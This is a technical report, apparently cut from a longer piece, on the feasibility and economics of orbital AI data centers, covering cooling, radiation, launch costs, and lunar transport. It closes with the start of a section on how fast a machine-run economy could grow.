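Google has launched one satellite for Project Suncatcher, its research program on AI in orbit. The satellite is the size of a refrigerator and went up on October 1 with four of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs (Maxwell, 2026, *Google Launches AI Data Center Prototype Into Orbit on SpaceX Rocket*). By the end of the month, one of the chips had produced its first AI response (Beals, 2026, *We’ve received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*). Google will run experiments on the satellite for a year (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *As companies pour billions into Earth-based AI infrastructure*). Two more satellites are due in 2027. Google eventually wants clusters of about 80 satellites but has not built any yet.

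SpaceX has a much larger plan and has not yet launched any of it. In June 2026 it showed the design of AI1, a satellite 70 meters from tip to tip. On November 25 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, approved up to a million such satellites, which SpaceX calls Starmind. The approval carries conditions and defers part of the application, according to EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026). *FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) lists the deadlines: one satellite by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and the rest by 2040. A fleet that only just met the 2035 and 2038 deadlines would double about every 15 months between them. But the deadlines are a poor forecast, because they are only the minimum SpaceX must meet to keep its license, and the first allows seven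 years for a single satellite.

The startup Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram test satellite with one Nvidia H100 chip in 2025, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. Rising's *Data Centers in Space* (2026) reports that Starcloud has asked the FCC to approve 88,000 satellites with a combined 20 gigawatts of computing. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had 12 working satellites by May 2026, and its operators had run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit. They plan to add many more satellites.

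These flights show that AI chips can run in orbit, but on a very small scale. According to Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), a million AI1 satellites would generate 120 gigawatts and power up to 100 million chips day and night, or up to 100 chips per satellite.

### Nearly constant sunlight

Most satellites in low orbit spend about a third of each lap in Earth's shadow. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit avoids most of this by following the line between day and night, crossing the equator at about six in the morning and six in the evening, local time. The orbit would normally lose this alignment as Earth travels around the Sun, but the pull of the bulge around Earth's equator slowly turns the orbit's plane. If the orbit is tilted about 98 degrees from the equator, the plane turns once a year and keeps facing the Sun.

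Even in this orbit, a satellite at an altitude of 650 kilometers spends up to 20 minutes of each revolution in Earth's shadow for roughly three months a year. While in shadow, it has to run on batteries or pause its chips.

Above the atmosphere, a square meter facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts, or about 11,900 kilowatt-hours over a year of constant light. In a sunny desert, a fixed panel receives roughly 2,400 kilowatt-hours per square meter a year, and one that tracks the Sun receives up to about 3,500. A panel in orbit therefore yields three to five times as much, which is also Forethought's estimate. Google estimates up to eight times because it compares orbit with a panel at mid-latitude. The lower range is the fairer comparison, since a company building on Earth can choose a sunny place. However, the ratio leaves out the batteries or gas turbines that the company would need at night.

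AI1's solar panels would deliver 150 kilowatts at 250 watts per square meter, according to Quartz (2026). That requires 600 square meters of panels that convert about 18% of the sunlight hitting them, which ordinary silicon cells can do.

The solar cells lose output over time. Protons and electrons knock atoms out of place in the silicon, and the resulting defects trap electrons before they can reach the wires. Glass covers stop the lower-energy particles, but ultraviolet light can darken the covers and the glue beneath them. Repeated heating and cooling also strain the joints between cells, though less in a dawn-dusk orbit than in one that enters shadow 15 times a day. If AI1's chips draw 120 kilowatts on average, its panels can lose 4.4% of their output every year and still meet that demand after five years, as long as the pumps and radios use little power.

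More sunlight does not make the whole system cheaper. In November 2026 Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, said computing in orbit could cost up to 100 times as much as on Earth. She wanted to "explore all the terrestrial options before we go extraterrestrial", according to The Information's *Google Energy Chief*. Forethought estimates a far lower cost, even at a fairly high launch price, and most of its case depends on how far that price falls.

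### Getting rid of the heat

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In a vacuum, this heat can leave only as infrared light from the surface of a radiator. The power that a radiator can remove is

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴ − Q

Here ε is the emissivity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the surface emits infrared. White paint has an emissivity of about 0.9. The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, A is the radiating area in square meters, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and Q is the heat the surface absorbs from the Sun and Earth. Because the heat emitted rises with the fourth power of temperature, a radiator at 60°C gives off almost twice as much heat as one at 10°C.

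TechSpot puts AI1's radiators at up to 110 square meters. Reports of the power they must handle vary between 120 and 150 kilowatts because SpaceX gives both, the first as an average and the second as a peak. Quartz took these figures from the June video, and Notebookcheck found the same two on SpaceX's Starmind website. With an emissivity of 0.9, the equation gives these temperatures:

| Heat to remove | Both sides radiate, no absorbed heat | Both sides radiate, with heat from Earth | One side radiates, no absorbed heat |
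|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 48°C | 56°C | 109°C |
| 150 kW | 67°C | 73°C | 131°C |

The column with heat from Earth assumes that the panel is edge-on to both the Sun and Earth. In that position, it absorbs about 12 kilowatts of infrared emitted by Earth. If the panel turned one white face to the Sun, it would absorb about 30 kilowatts more.

According to Forethought, modern chips automatically slow down at about 83 to 85°C, and their coolant has to be 15 to 25 degrees cooler, so it can be at most 40 to 60°C. AI1 could therefore run at 120 kilowatts, but with little margin, because the coolant has to be somewhat warmer than the radiator's surface. At 150 kilowatts, the radiator is too hot for more than a short burst. The design is plausible only if both sides of the radiator emit heat, and a forecast that assumes each satellite runs at 150 kilowatts all day overstates its computing by a quarter.

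The weight is harder to believe. BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* gives 70 kilowatts per ton, which implies a satellite of about 2.1 tons. Radiators like those on the International Space Station remove about 13 watts per kilogram, so enough of them to remove 150 kilowatts would weigh over 11 tonnes. Forethought expects carbon fiber panels with warmer coolant to remove 170 to 360 watts per kilogram, which would cut the weight to between 0.4 and 0.9 tonnes. But nobody has flown such radiators at this size, and panels NASA has tested on the ground suggest only about 90 watts per kilogram, or 1.7 tonnes.

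The same 2.1 tons must also include the solar panels and the chips. Google estimates that a current 575-kilogram Starlink satellite generates about 28 kilowatts. That is 49 kilowatts per tonne, without AI servers or a large radiator. Thirteen ordinary eight-chip servers, which together would draw 150 kilowatts, would weigh another 1.7 tonnes. SpaceX can leave out the servers' cases and fans, but it still has to generate far more power per tonne than its best satellites do, while adding the heaviest parts of a data center.

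*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes panels that combine solar cells, chips and radiator, which would save the weight of a separate radiator. The physics is favorable because a flat panel that faces the Sun, absorbs all its light and radiates equally well from both sides settles at about 58°C. Chips mounted on the panel would add no further heat, since their power comes from the same sunlight. The panel would still have to spread their heat evenly, because each chip releases hundreds of watts over a few square centimeters.

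We can learn little about continuous cooling from Google's prototype. Maxwell reports that its chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down, because Google put them inside a ready-made satellite from Planet Labs.

### Radiation damages chips slowly and causes sudden errors

Particle radiation affects chips in two ways. Over years, it leaves electric charge in their insulating layers and changes how the transistors switch. Engineers measure this slow damage by the radiation dose, which is the energy the particles deposit, expressed in rad. A single particle can also flip a stored bit or disturb a calculation without harming the chip. A chip that easily tolerates the total dose can therefore still make frequent errors.

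Google tested both effects before its launch by putting a Trillium TPU and its host computer in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis, while the chip ran AI models and memory tests (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025, *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*). The team expects a chip in low orbit, shielded by the equivalent of 10 millimeters of aluminum, to receive about 150 rad a year, or 750 rad in a five-year mission. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad. One chip received 15,000 rad, 20 times the expected five-year dose, without any permanent failure due to dose.

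The beam caused temporary errors much earlier. The table converts the dose per error into a rate in orbit at 150 rad a year.

| Error | Average dose per error | Expected rate in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong result that nothing detects | 17 rad | 9 a year per chip |
| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rad | 3.4 a year per chip |
| Crash of the host's memory | 400 rad | 1 in 2.7 years |
| Crash of the host's processor | 450 rad | 1 in 3 years |
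| Crash of the TPU | 5,000 rad | 1 in 33 years |

For a chip that answers one request a second, nine undetected errors a year is about one per 3 million answers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this rate probably acceptable for running models but say its effect on training needs more study.

Training is more vulnerable because thousands of chips contribute to one result. In a cluster of 16,384 chips, these rates imply an undetected error every three and a half minutes and an uncorrectable memory error every nine minutes. Forethought estimates only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors per chip per year. The beam test implies at least 34 times as many, and it is better evidence because it measured a modern AI chip directly.

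The test leaves several risks unmeasured. If one chip in 20 were unusually weak, a test of a single chip would miss the weakness 95% of the time, and a test of ten chips would miss it 60% of the time. At its settings, the beam delivers a five-year dose in between 45 seconds and about six hours, so the test could not show how radiation combines with years of heat and aging. The beam also contained no heavy ions, which are rarer in space than protons but deposit far more energy and can trigger a short circuit that destroys a chip. Maxwell reports that Google later repeated some of the tests after finding that the original setup shielded the chip more than a satellite would. The newer estimate is about one error per million operations, roughly three times the original rate.

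Memory can store extra bits to detect and correct bits flipped by radiation, which takes about 12.5% more memory. This does not help with errors in the calculation itself, for which *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends repeating critical calculations, checking outputs for plausibility and saving progress often. Radiation-hardened chips are another option, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rejects them for this purpose because they cost more, perform worse and are several generations behind. TechSpot reports that SpaceX's first satellites will use Nvidia chips, but later ones will use hardened chips from Terafab, a chip project SpaceX shares with Tesla and Intel.

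Google's figures all apply to low orbit. Earth's magnetic field traps protons in a belt that begins at about 1,000 kilometers, and the dose rises steeply toward it. SpaceX's license covers altitudes from 500 to 1,002 kilometers (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). If the dose in the highest orbits were 2.7 times Google's estimate, memory with the same shielding would absorb 2,000 rad within five years. The dose inside the belt would be much higher.

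On the flight to Mars, a detector on the Curiosity rover measured radiation at a rate of less than 20 rad a year, well below the dose in low orbit. But deep space has no magnetic field to deflect heavy ions, and one large solar storm can deliver more than a normal year's dose within days. Unlike a satellite, a lunar factory could protect its servers by burying them under a few meters of soil.

### When nobody can replace a chip

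Technicians can replace failed chips in a data center on Earth, but a chip that fails in orbit stays out of service, and its share of the solar panels and radiators is wasted. Forethought estimates this loss using data from a cluster of 16,384 H100 chips in which Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days. It puts the failure rate at about 9% a year, so 38% of the chips would have failed after five years (1 − 0.91⁵).

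Both steps are uncertain. The 9% yearly rate must exclude some of the 419 failures, presumably those outside the chips and their memory, because counting all of them would give about 17%. Some failures on Earth are also fixed by a restart, and a satellite would not lose a chip to those. An operator could test chips hard before launch and discard the weak ones. However, satellites face launch vibration and heavy ions, which data centers on Earth do not, and a broken pump in orbit could disable all of a satellite's chips at once. AI1 has spare pumping loops for this reason.

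Forethought accounts for the loss by adding 38% to the cost of launch and of everything except the chips. The right surcharge depends on whether the operator needs to meet its computing target on average or until the last day. Over five years, the satellites would average about 80% of their initial computing, so launching 25% more computing would keep the average at the target. Keeping full capacity until the last day would require launching 60% more. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also see spare chips as the simplest solution.

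This rate of loss hardly matters for a lunar industry that still trades with Earth. If the industry has one 130-kilogram server per 100 tonnes of machinery, replacing 9% of its servers each year takes about 12 kilograms of imports per 100 tonnes. But an industry cut off from Earth would lose half its chips in a little over seven years, and if it kept growing, the surviving chips would have to control more and more machines.

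### Why running models is easier than training them

A satellite running an AI model to answer questions can operate almost independently. A hundred chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the same as an H100, hold 8 terabytes, which is enough for several copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Only the questions and answers have to travel between the satellite and the ground, and the trip takes milliseconds.

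Training requires constant traffic between satellites. Thousands of chips work on different examples, and after every step they have to combine their proposed changes to the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per change, a full set of changes is 16 terabits. The fastest commercial laser links between satellites carry about 100 gigabits per second, so sending one set over such a link would take 160 seconds. At 10 terabits per second, roughly what Google thinks a cluster needs, it would take 1.6 seconds.

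Data centers on Earth already use optical equipment this fast, but it needs much more light than satellites usually receive from one another. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that after 5,000 kilometers a laser beam has spread to a spot at least 95 meters in radius. A 10-centimeter telescope collects at most 1.6 microwatts from it, and the fast equipment needs about 240 microwatts. The light collected falls with the square of the distance, so satellites within a few hundred kilometers would receive enough. Below about five kilometers, several beams fit side by side without overlapping, which raises the capacity further.

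Google therefore wants to fly 81 satellites in a cluster two kilometers across, with neighbors 100 to 200 meters apart. Its simulations indicate that the cluster would need little fuel to stay together, since each satellite would follow a natural orbit around the center. In the laboratory, the team sent 800 gigabits per second each way over a short distance. This is promising, but it is less than a tenth of the target, and nobody has yet tested such a link between satellites flying in formation.

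Starcloud wants to avoid laser links by docking modules of about 40 megawatts to a common frame and connecting them by cable. That would solve the bandwidth problem, but robots would have to assemble a structure far larger than anything now in orbit. Researchers are also working on training methods that let chips exchange updates less often, which may help sooner. Until one of these approaches works, orbital data centers will probably run models trained on Earth.

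### Debris and crowded orbits

A million satellites would be about 50 times as many as now orbit Earth, and most would compete for the same sunlit orbits. Forethought considers the danger from debris modest, because Starlink has had no confirmed failure from a debris strike in about 27,000 satellite-years. But that record is also statistically compatible with a rate of one failure in 9,000 satellite-years. AI1's solar panels have nearly six times the area of a current Starlink satellite's, so debris would hit them more often. If the failure rate rose in proportion to panel area, a million satellites could suffer more than 600 such failures a year.

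A dead satellite cannot steer to avoid collisions. At 500 kilometers, the thin upper atmosphere usually drags it down within several years. Near 1,000 kilometers, a compact satellite can stay up for centuries, although one with large, light panels would come down sooner. The worst case is Kessler syndrome, a chain reaction in which each collision creates debris that causes more collisions, until an entire range of altitudes is unusable.

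SpaceX's satellites already maneuver automatically to avoid predicted collisions more than 300,000 times a year, or 35 to 40 times per satellite. At the same rate, a million satellites would make more than one such maneuver every second. The number could be much higher, because the number of pairs that might collide grows with the square of the number of satellites. SpaceX can avoid much of this by keeping its own satellites in lanes where they all move in the same direction and drift past each other slowly, but that requires cooperation from other operators. A dawn-dusk orbit works equally well in either direction, and satellites circling in opposite directions at the same altitude could meet almost head-on above the equator, where their orbits cross, at about 15 kilometers per second.

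The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's decision, because so many satellites would spoil observations of the night sky. The Secure World Foundation, which works on the sustainable use of space, had asked for a review of the effects on astronomy and on the atmosphere, where old satellites burn up. Smith reports that the FCC considered both subjects outside its jurisdiction.

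If each satellite lasts five years, as Starlink satellites do, SpaceX would have to launch 200,000 replacements a year to keep a million in orbit, 80 times the roughly 2,500 Starlink satellites it launched in 2025. If each weighs about two tons, roughly 400,000 tons of old satellites would burn up in the atmosphere every year, far more material than meteoroids bring in.

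## Starship, the price of launch and the cost of orbital computing

To launch 200,000 AI satellites a year, SpaceX needs a rocket that costs far less and flies far more often than any in regular service. It is developing Starship for this purpose. Starship's booster, Super Heavy, lifts the upper stage, Ship, out of the thick part of the atmosphere. SpaceX wants both stages to return to the launch site, where two mechanical arms on the tower would catch them in the air.

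### What Starship has done so far

Starship first flew in 2023. It first reached orbit on September 28, 2026, and released 26 Starlink satellites on that flight. SpaceX planned to catch both stages on the next flight, the fifteenth.

Flight 15 lifted off on November 13. The booster's engines stopped too early on the way back, and its guidance system steered it away from the tower and toward the Gulf of Mexico (Greenwood, 2026, *What Elon Musk’s SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions*). It exploded over the water (Inquisitr, 2026, *SpaceX catches Starship from space for the first time*). The upper stage, Ship, circled Earth 14 times, and the tower caught it the next day, 22.5 hours after launch. SpaceX had caught three boosters before but had never tried to catch an upper stage, which returns from much higher and faster (Wall, 2026, *What's next for SpaceX's Starship after epic Flight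 15 chopsticks catch?*).

The catch is good evidence that Ship can survive reentry, which heats its underside to more than 1,400°C. It is weaker evidence that Ship can fly again cheaply, because SpaceX does not yet know how much of the heat shield needs repair. The company has twice reused a booster but has not yet reused a Ship. The Ship it caught could fly again within weeks, according to *Elon Musk is already planning a bigger Starship* (Gene, 2026).

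The lost booster could delay the next flight. After a booster failed on its return in May, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, took until July 13 to close its review (BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. agency closes Starship review ahead of SpaceX’s next test flight*, 2026), 52 days after the flight. A review of the same length would now last until early January.

Starship flew four times between May 22 and November 13, or about once every 58 days. In August Musk predicted at least one flight a day "probably a year from now" (Wall 2026, *SpaceX wants to launch next Starship this month (and catch it, too)*). He also predicted that the next flight would take place that month, but it took place at the end of September. His target for 2030 is 10,000 flights a year. To reach that rate by the end of 2030, SpaceX would have to double its flight rate about every four and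 a half months.

### How reuse lowers the cost

Forethought estimates what a Starship launch costs SpaceX by spreading the cost of each stage over its flights:

cost per kilogram = (B/b + S/s + F) / P

B is the cost of building a booster, about $60 million, and b is the number of flights it makes. S is the cost of building a Ship, about $30 million, and s is the number of flights it makes. F is the cost of operations and repairs per flight, and P is the payload in kilograms.

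If SpaceX throws both stages away, a flight costs $95 million and carries 200 tonnes, or $475 a kilogram. Reusable stages carry less payload because they need fuel and equipment for landing.

| Flights per booster | Flights per Ship | Operations per flight | Payload | Cost per kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $5 million | 200 t | $475 |
| 10 | 1 | $5 million | 180 t | $228 |
| 10 | 10 | $5 million | 150 t | $93 |
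| 25 | 25 | $4 million | 150 t | $51 |
| 50 | 50 | $3 million | 150 t | $32 |
| 100 | 100 | $2 million | 150 t | $19 |

Most of the savings from reuse come in the first few flights. By 25 flights, operations cost more per flight than each flight's share of building the rocket, so further savings depend mainly on cheaper operations. If operations stayed at $5 million per flight, launching on a rocket that flew 100 times would still cost $39 a kilogram. Even a rocket that never wore out would need about $900,000 of propellant and perhaps $1.1 million of ground operations per flight, so the cost can't fall much below $13 a kilogram with a 150-tonne payload.

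The payload Forethought assumes may be too high for the current Starship. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the June version of its prospectus, gives 100 tonnes for the current version, V3, when both stages return. At 100 tonnes, ten flights lower the cost only to $140 a kilogram, and it takes 18 flights to reach $100. SpaceX has reflown one Falcon 9 booster 34 times, but Forethought considers about 15 reuses typical, and Falcon 9's upper stage doesn't return.

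The next version, V4, could carry up to 200 tonnes. At the same cost per flight, that would lower the ten-flight figure to $70 a kilogram. But V4 will be longer, with nine engines on the upper stage instead of six and over 60% more propellant, so it will probably cost more to build and fly.

Accidents also limit reuse. If SpaceX loses a booster on one flight in ten, its boosters will average at most ten flights, however durable they are. To average 25 flights, it can lose a booster on no more than one flight in 25.

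### What customers pay

The figures above are costs to SpaceX. Customers pay a launch price, which Forethought puts at roughly $1,500 a kilogram today. That seems low for Falcon 9, the company's main rocket. SpaceX charges $67 million a launch, according to the investor Tunguz, and the reusable version carries about 17 tonnes, so a customer who fills the rocket pays about $3,900 a kilogram.

Falcon 9's history also shows that reuse doesn't always make launches cheaper for customers. SpaceX cites a NASA estimate of about $2,700 a kilogram for the first Falcon 9 in 2010, years before the company reused a booster. Without adjusting for inflation, today's price per kilogram is no lower, even when the rocket uses all its fuel to carry its maximum load of 23 tonnes.

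Competition is unlikely to force launch prices down soon. Forethought puts the nearest competitors three to five years behind Starship, and China's Long March 9 is not due to fly before 2030. SpaceX can launch its own AI satellites at cost, while Google and Starcloud have to pay whatever it charges, which gives SpaceX power over its competitors in AI.

SpaceX also has to recover what it spends on development, which Forethought's model leaves out. The company spent $3 billion on Starship research and development in 2025. Spread over 145 flights of 150 tonnes, that adds $138 a kilogram, but over 10,000 flights it adds $2. A low cost per kilogram therefore depends on frequent flights as well as reusable rockets.

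### One gigawatt on Earth and in orbit

The economic case for orbital data centers rests on cheap solar power. Forethought calculates that a Starlink-type solar array that supplies one kilowatt continuously for five years costs $1,198 and weighs 17.56 kilograms. On Earth, solar panels with batteries and a gas turbine as backup cost $5,590 for the same kilowatt. Orbit is cheaper if launching the array costs less than the difference:

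($5,590 − $1,198) / 17.56 kg = $250 per kg

This calculation favors orbit because it spreads the full cost of the plant on Earth over only five years, although most of the equipment lasts much longer. If the plant ran for 20 years, five years of power would cost about $1,500 before interest, and the break-even launch cost would fall to about $18 a kilogram, or about $39 if the batteries had to be replaced after ten years. But a plant without gas backup needs far more batteries and costs $20,307 per kilowatt, which raises the five-year break-even to almost $1,100 a kilogram.

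Forethought's comparison of whole data centers is fairer, since it spreads the cost of buildings and power plants on Earth over 20 years. The table gives the cost of one gigawatt of computing for five years. Every total includes $25.6 billion for chips and other computing hardware.

| Location | Main assumptions | Total | Without computing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Power from the grid | $37.6 billion | $12.0 billion |
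| Earth | Own solar power with gas backup | $36.8 billion | $11.2 billion |
| Earth | Own power, with batteries for full backup | $42.5 billion | $16.9 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $250/kg | $48.2 billion | $22.6 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $100/kg, servers 17% lighter | $35.0 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Orbit | Launch at $50/kg, servers 54% lighter | $30.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

In one model, orbital computing breaks even at a launch cost of about $100 a kilogram, but only if engineers also make the servers lighter. SpaceX says it aims to cut the cost of reaching orbit by at least 99% from a historical average of $18,500 a kilogram. A cut of exactly 99% would bring it to $185, which is still above the model's break-even cost.

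At $100, orbit is only $1.8 billion, or about 5%, cheaper than the best option on Earth, so small changes in the assumptions can reverse the result. The next table starts from the $35.0 billion case and changes one assumption at a time. The radiator figure is Forethought's own, and the others follow from its estimates, including the roughly 41,000 tonnes of satellites per gigawatt that its slow growth scenario implies.

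| Changed assumption | Effect | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at $200/kg | +$4.1 billion | $39.1 billion |
| Launch at $1,500/kg | +$57 billion | $92 billion |
| Radiators as heavy as the space station's | +$3.5 billion | $38.5 billion |
| Computing hardware costs 10% more | +$2.6 billion | $37.6 billion |
| 17% of chips fail each year instead of 9% | +$1.5 billion | $36.5 billion |
| No chips fail | −$2.6 billion | $32.4 billion |
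| Satellites as light as SpaceX's figures for AI1 | −$2.3 billion | $32.7 billion |

The cost of orbital computing depends most on launch, so it matters whether a company pays SpaceX's internal cost or the price it charges customers. If launch cost SpaceX $100 a kilogram but it charged Google $500, Google would pay about $51 billion for a gigawatt of orbital computing that would cost SpaceX $35 billion.

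Launch delays are also expensive. Spread over five years, $25.6 billion of computing hardware costs about $430 million a month, even when idle. Holding the chips for just over four months before launch would cancel orbit's $1.8 billion advantage.

But delays on the ground can also be a reason to build in orbit. In many parts of the United States, a new data center can wait up to five years for a connection to the grid. A company that builds its own power plant can avoid most of that wait, as xAI, now part of SpaceX, did when it opened a data center in Memphis in 122 days. Building in orbit would therefore save the most time where local opposition or a shortage of turbines prevents companies from building their own plants.

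### How fast orbital computing could grow

Forethought describes a slow scenario and a fast one. The hardware costs in the last row assume $25.6 billion per gigawatt.

| | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Starship can fly again quickly | Mid-2030 | 2027 |
| Fleet | 18 Starships in 2031 | At least 48 by early 2028 |
| Time between flights of one Starship | 6 days | 1 day |
| Launches in a year | 1,095 in 2031 | More than 10,000 in 2028 |
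| Computing in orbit | About 4 GW launched in 2031 | Up to 100 GW by the end of 2030 |
| Cost of computing hardware | About $100 billion | Up to $2.6 trillion |

In the slow scenario, orbital data centers add very little to the world's computing capacity. Forethought cites forecasts of perhaps 100 gigawatts of new data centers on Earth by 2030. If each Starship carried 100 tonnes instead of 150, the 1,095 launches would deliver about 2.7 gigawatts.

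The fast scenario requires SpaceX to go from one Starship flight every two months to 27 a day, or about 10,000 a year, by 2028. At 41,000 tonnes per gigawatt, 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 launches, or nearly three years at that rate. Starship began delivering Starlink satellites in 2026, as the scenario assumes, but SpaceX has yet to show that it can fly the same Ship twice.

Both scenarios require more Starship launches than the FAA now allows. The agency has approved a total of 145 flights a year across Starship's launch sites, enough for about half a gigawatt of computing. The slow scenario needs more than seven times as many launches, and the fast one about 70 times as many. Forethought expects regulators to raise the limit because two executive orders from 2025 direct agencies to speed up launch approvals. But such a large increase could provoke opposition, and a later administration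 might be less favorable.

Forethought thinks that by the time Starship can fly this often, the limit is more likely to be chips than launches. In that case, launching chips into orbit would mostly move computing off Earth and add little to the total. SpaceX hopes to make more chips through Terafab, which has a long-term goal of one terawatt of computing hardware a year. But according to the prospectus, SpaceX and its partners have not yet agreed on specific projects, dates or spending.

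Musk has said that within two or three years "the lowest-cost place to put AI will be space". SpaceX expects to begin launching its AI satellites as early as 2028, a more modest claim because it can launch them before they are competitive. SpaceX also refers to "unproven technologies" in its prospectus's risk warning, as quoted in The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

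Forethought, which is fairly optimistic about orbital computing, expects it to become competitive in three to five years if Starship stays on schedule. It does not expect orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030, but thinks much or even most new computing could go there during the 2030s. These forecasts assume that AI doesn't transform the economy first.

Google's Amanda Peterson Corio puts the cost of computing in orbit at up to 100 times the cost on Earth. Launch prices alone can't explain that gap, because Forethought's figures imply that orbital computing is only about two and a half times as expensive at a launch price of $1,500 a kilogram. A factor of 100 is more plausible for a few satellites built one at a time than for a large fleet.

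The slow scenario currently looks much more likely than the fast one. Starship's first two orbital flights removed some doubt about whether the rocket can work, but the fast scenario also needs thousands of flights a year, trillions of dollars' worth of chips and a very different launch limit, all within about four years.

### Why the Moon costs more

Starship uses nearly all its propellant to reach low Earth orbit. To land on the Moon from there, it must change its speed by about six kilometers per second. The rocket equation gives the propellant this takes:

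starting mass / landed mass = e^(Δv / v)

Here Δv is the change in speed and v is the exhaust speed, about 3.7 kilometers per second for Starship's vacuum engines. The ratio is about five, so each kilogram that lands, including the ship itself, needs about four kilograms of propellant. If an empty Ship weighs 120 tonnes and carries 100 tonnes of cargo, it needs about 890 tonnes of propellant, or nine tanker flights at 100 tonnes each.

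Including the cargo flight, landing 100 tonnes on the Moon takes ten launches. Metzger and colleagues assumed four kilograms in low orbit for each kilogram landed, which is too low for Starship. With ten kilograms in orbit for each kilogram landed, sending a 130-kilogram AI server to the Moon costs about $130,000 at a launch price of $100 a kilogram, instead of $52,000.

In NASA's plan for landing astronauts, tankers first fill a depot in orbit, and the lander then docks with the depot to refuel. *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* (Dinner, 2026) reports that Starship would have to refuel in two separate orbits for Artemis IV. Musk expects six to eight tanker flights, but Charlie Precourt, a member of NASA's safety panel, has suggested that it could take as many as 22 launches.

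One reason for the uncertainty is that liquid oxygen and methane slowly boil away, and tankers have to replace what is lost. Eight tankers would take about seven weeks to fill the depot if one flew every six days, and about a week if one flew every day. The crewed lander has to carry astronauts back up from the surface, so a one-way cargo ship should need less propellant.

The next table uses Forethought's figure of $14 million per flight when both stages fly ten times. The cargo flight costs $41 million because its Ship stays on the Moon. For comparison, the same rocket delivers 100 tonnes to low orbit for $140 a kilogram. The last column uses the 15-tonne payload of NASA's planned cargo landers.

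| Tanker flights | Total cost | Per kg, 100 t landed | Per kg, 15 t landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $125 million | $1,250 | $8,300 |
| 8 | $153 million | $1,530 | $10,200 |
| 22 | $349 million | $3,490 | $23,300 |

Even if a Ship carries 100 tonnes of cargo, delivering a kilogram to the Moon costs 9 to 25 times as much as delivering it to low orbit. These figures exclude the landing legs, engines and other equipment that a lunar Ship needs, and any profit for SpaceX.

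They also assume that refueling works. Starship has moved several tonnes of oxygen between its own tanks, but by late August SpaceX had not tried to transfer propellant from one ship to another, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026). In November Greenwood reported that nobody had done this on the scale a lunar mission requires.

If refueling works, transport should be a small part of the cost of a seed. One Starship could land 100 tonnes for $125 million to $349 million, and seven 15-tonne deliveries would cost $0.9 billion to $2.4 billion. At the space station's cost per tonne, the machines themselves would cost $36 billion.

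Regular imports would put more strain on launch capacity. At 95% closure, ten doublings of a 100-tonne seed would require 341 landings of 15 tonnes each. With eight tankers for each landing, that is about 3,100 launches, or 21 years at the current American limit.

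## How fast an automated economy could grow, on Earth and in space

Designers of space factories have mostly assumed a doubling time instead of calculating one. The 1980 team settled on one year before drawing up its mass budget, and Ellery's argument to investors is based on the assumption that each machine builds two more every six months. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has tried to calculate a doubling time from government statistics for an economy on Earth in which machines do all the work. This estimate is a useful benchmark for space because it shows how fast industry could copy itself when it already has the mines, suppliers and power plants it needs.

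### What each industry buys from the others

The US government regularly asks businesses what they buy and from whom, and publishes the answers as input-output tables. An entry might show how much electricity goes into a dollar's worth of aluminum, or how much aluminum goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) recounts that Wassily Leontief, who developed input-output analysis, used it in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 and was off by only a couple of percentage points.

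In the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder combines the 2017 tables, which cover 398 industries, with figures for how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. If people consume nothing, the output of every industry has three uses:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry, and g is the growth rate. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs an industry uses up, D the replacements for its worn-out equipment, and B the equipment it must hold. One mix of industries solves the equation without negative outputs, and its g is the fastest growth rate the economy can sustain. The doubling time is then 0.69/g.

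Growth is simple to calculate for a single industry. Suppose a machine shop worth $1 million makes $750,000 worth of new machines a year after paying for materials and power, and $50,000 worth of those replace worn-out ones. The shop grows by 70% a year, so it doubles in about a year.

The real economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of its output and nobody would be available to staff extra factories. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the real economy, and construction makes up almost 20%, compared with 5%. Robots and data centers together account for less than 2%.

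### About a year with present methods

The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times in months. Each row adds a cost to the row above.

| Costs included | Today's working hours | Round the clock, with maintenance breaks | No stops at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computing replace workers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fuel need more equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
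| New factories take time to build | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

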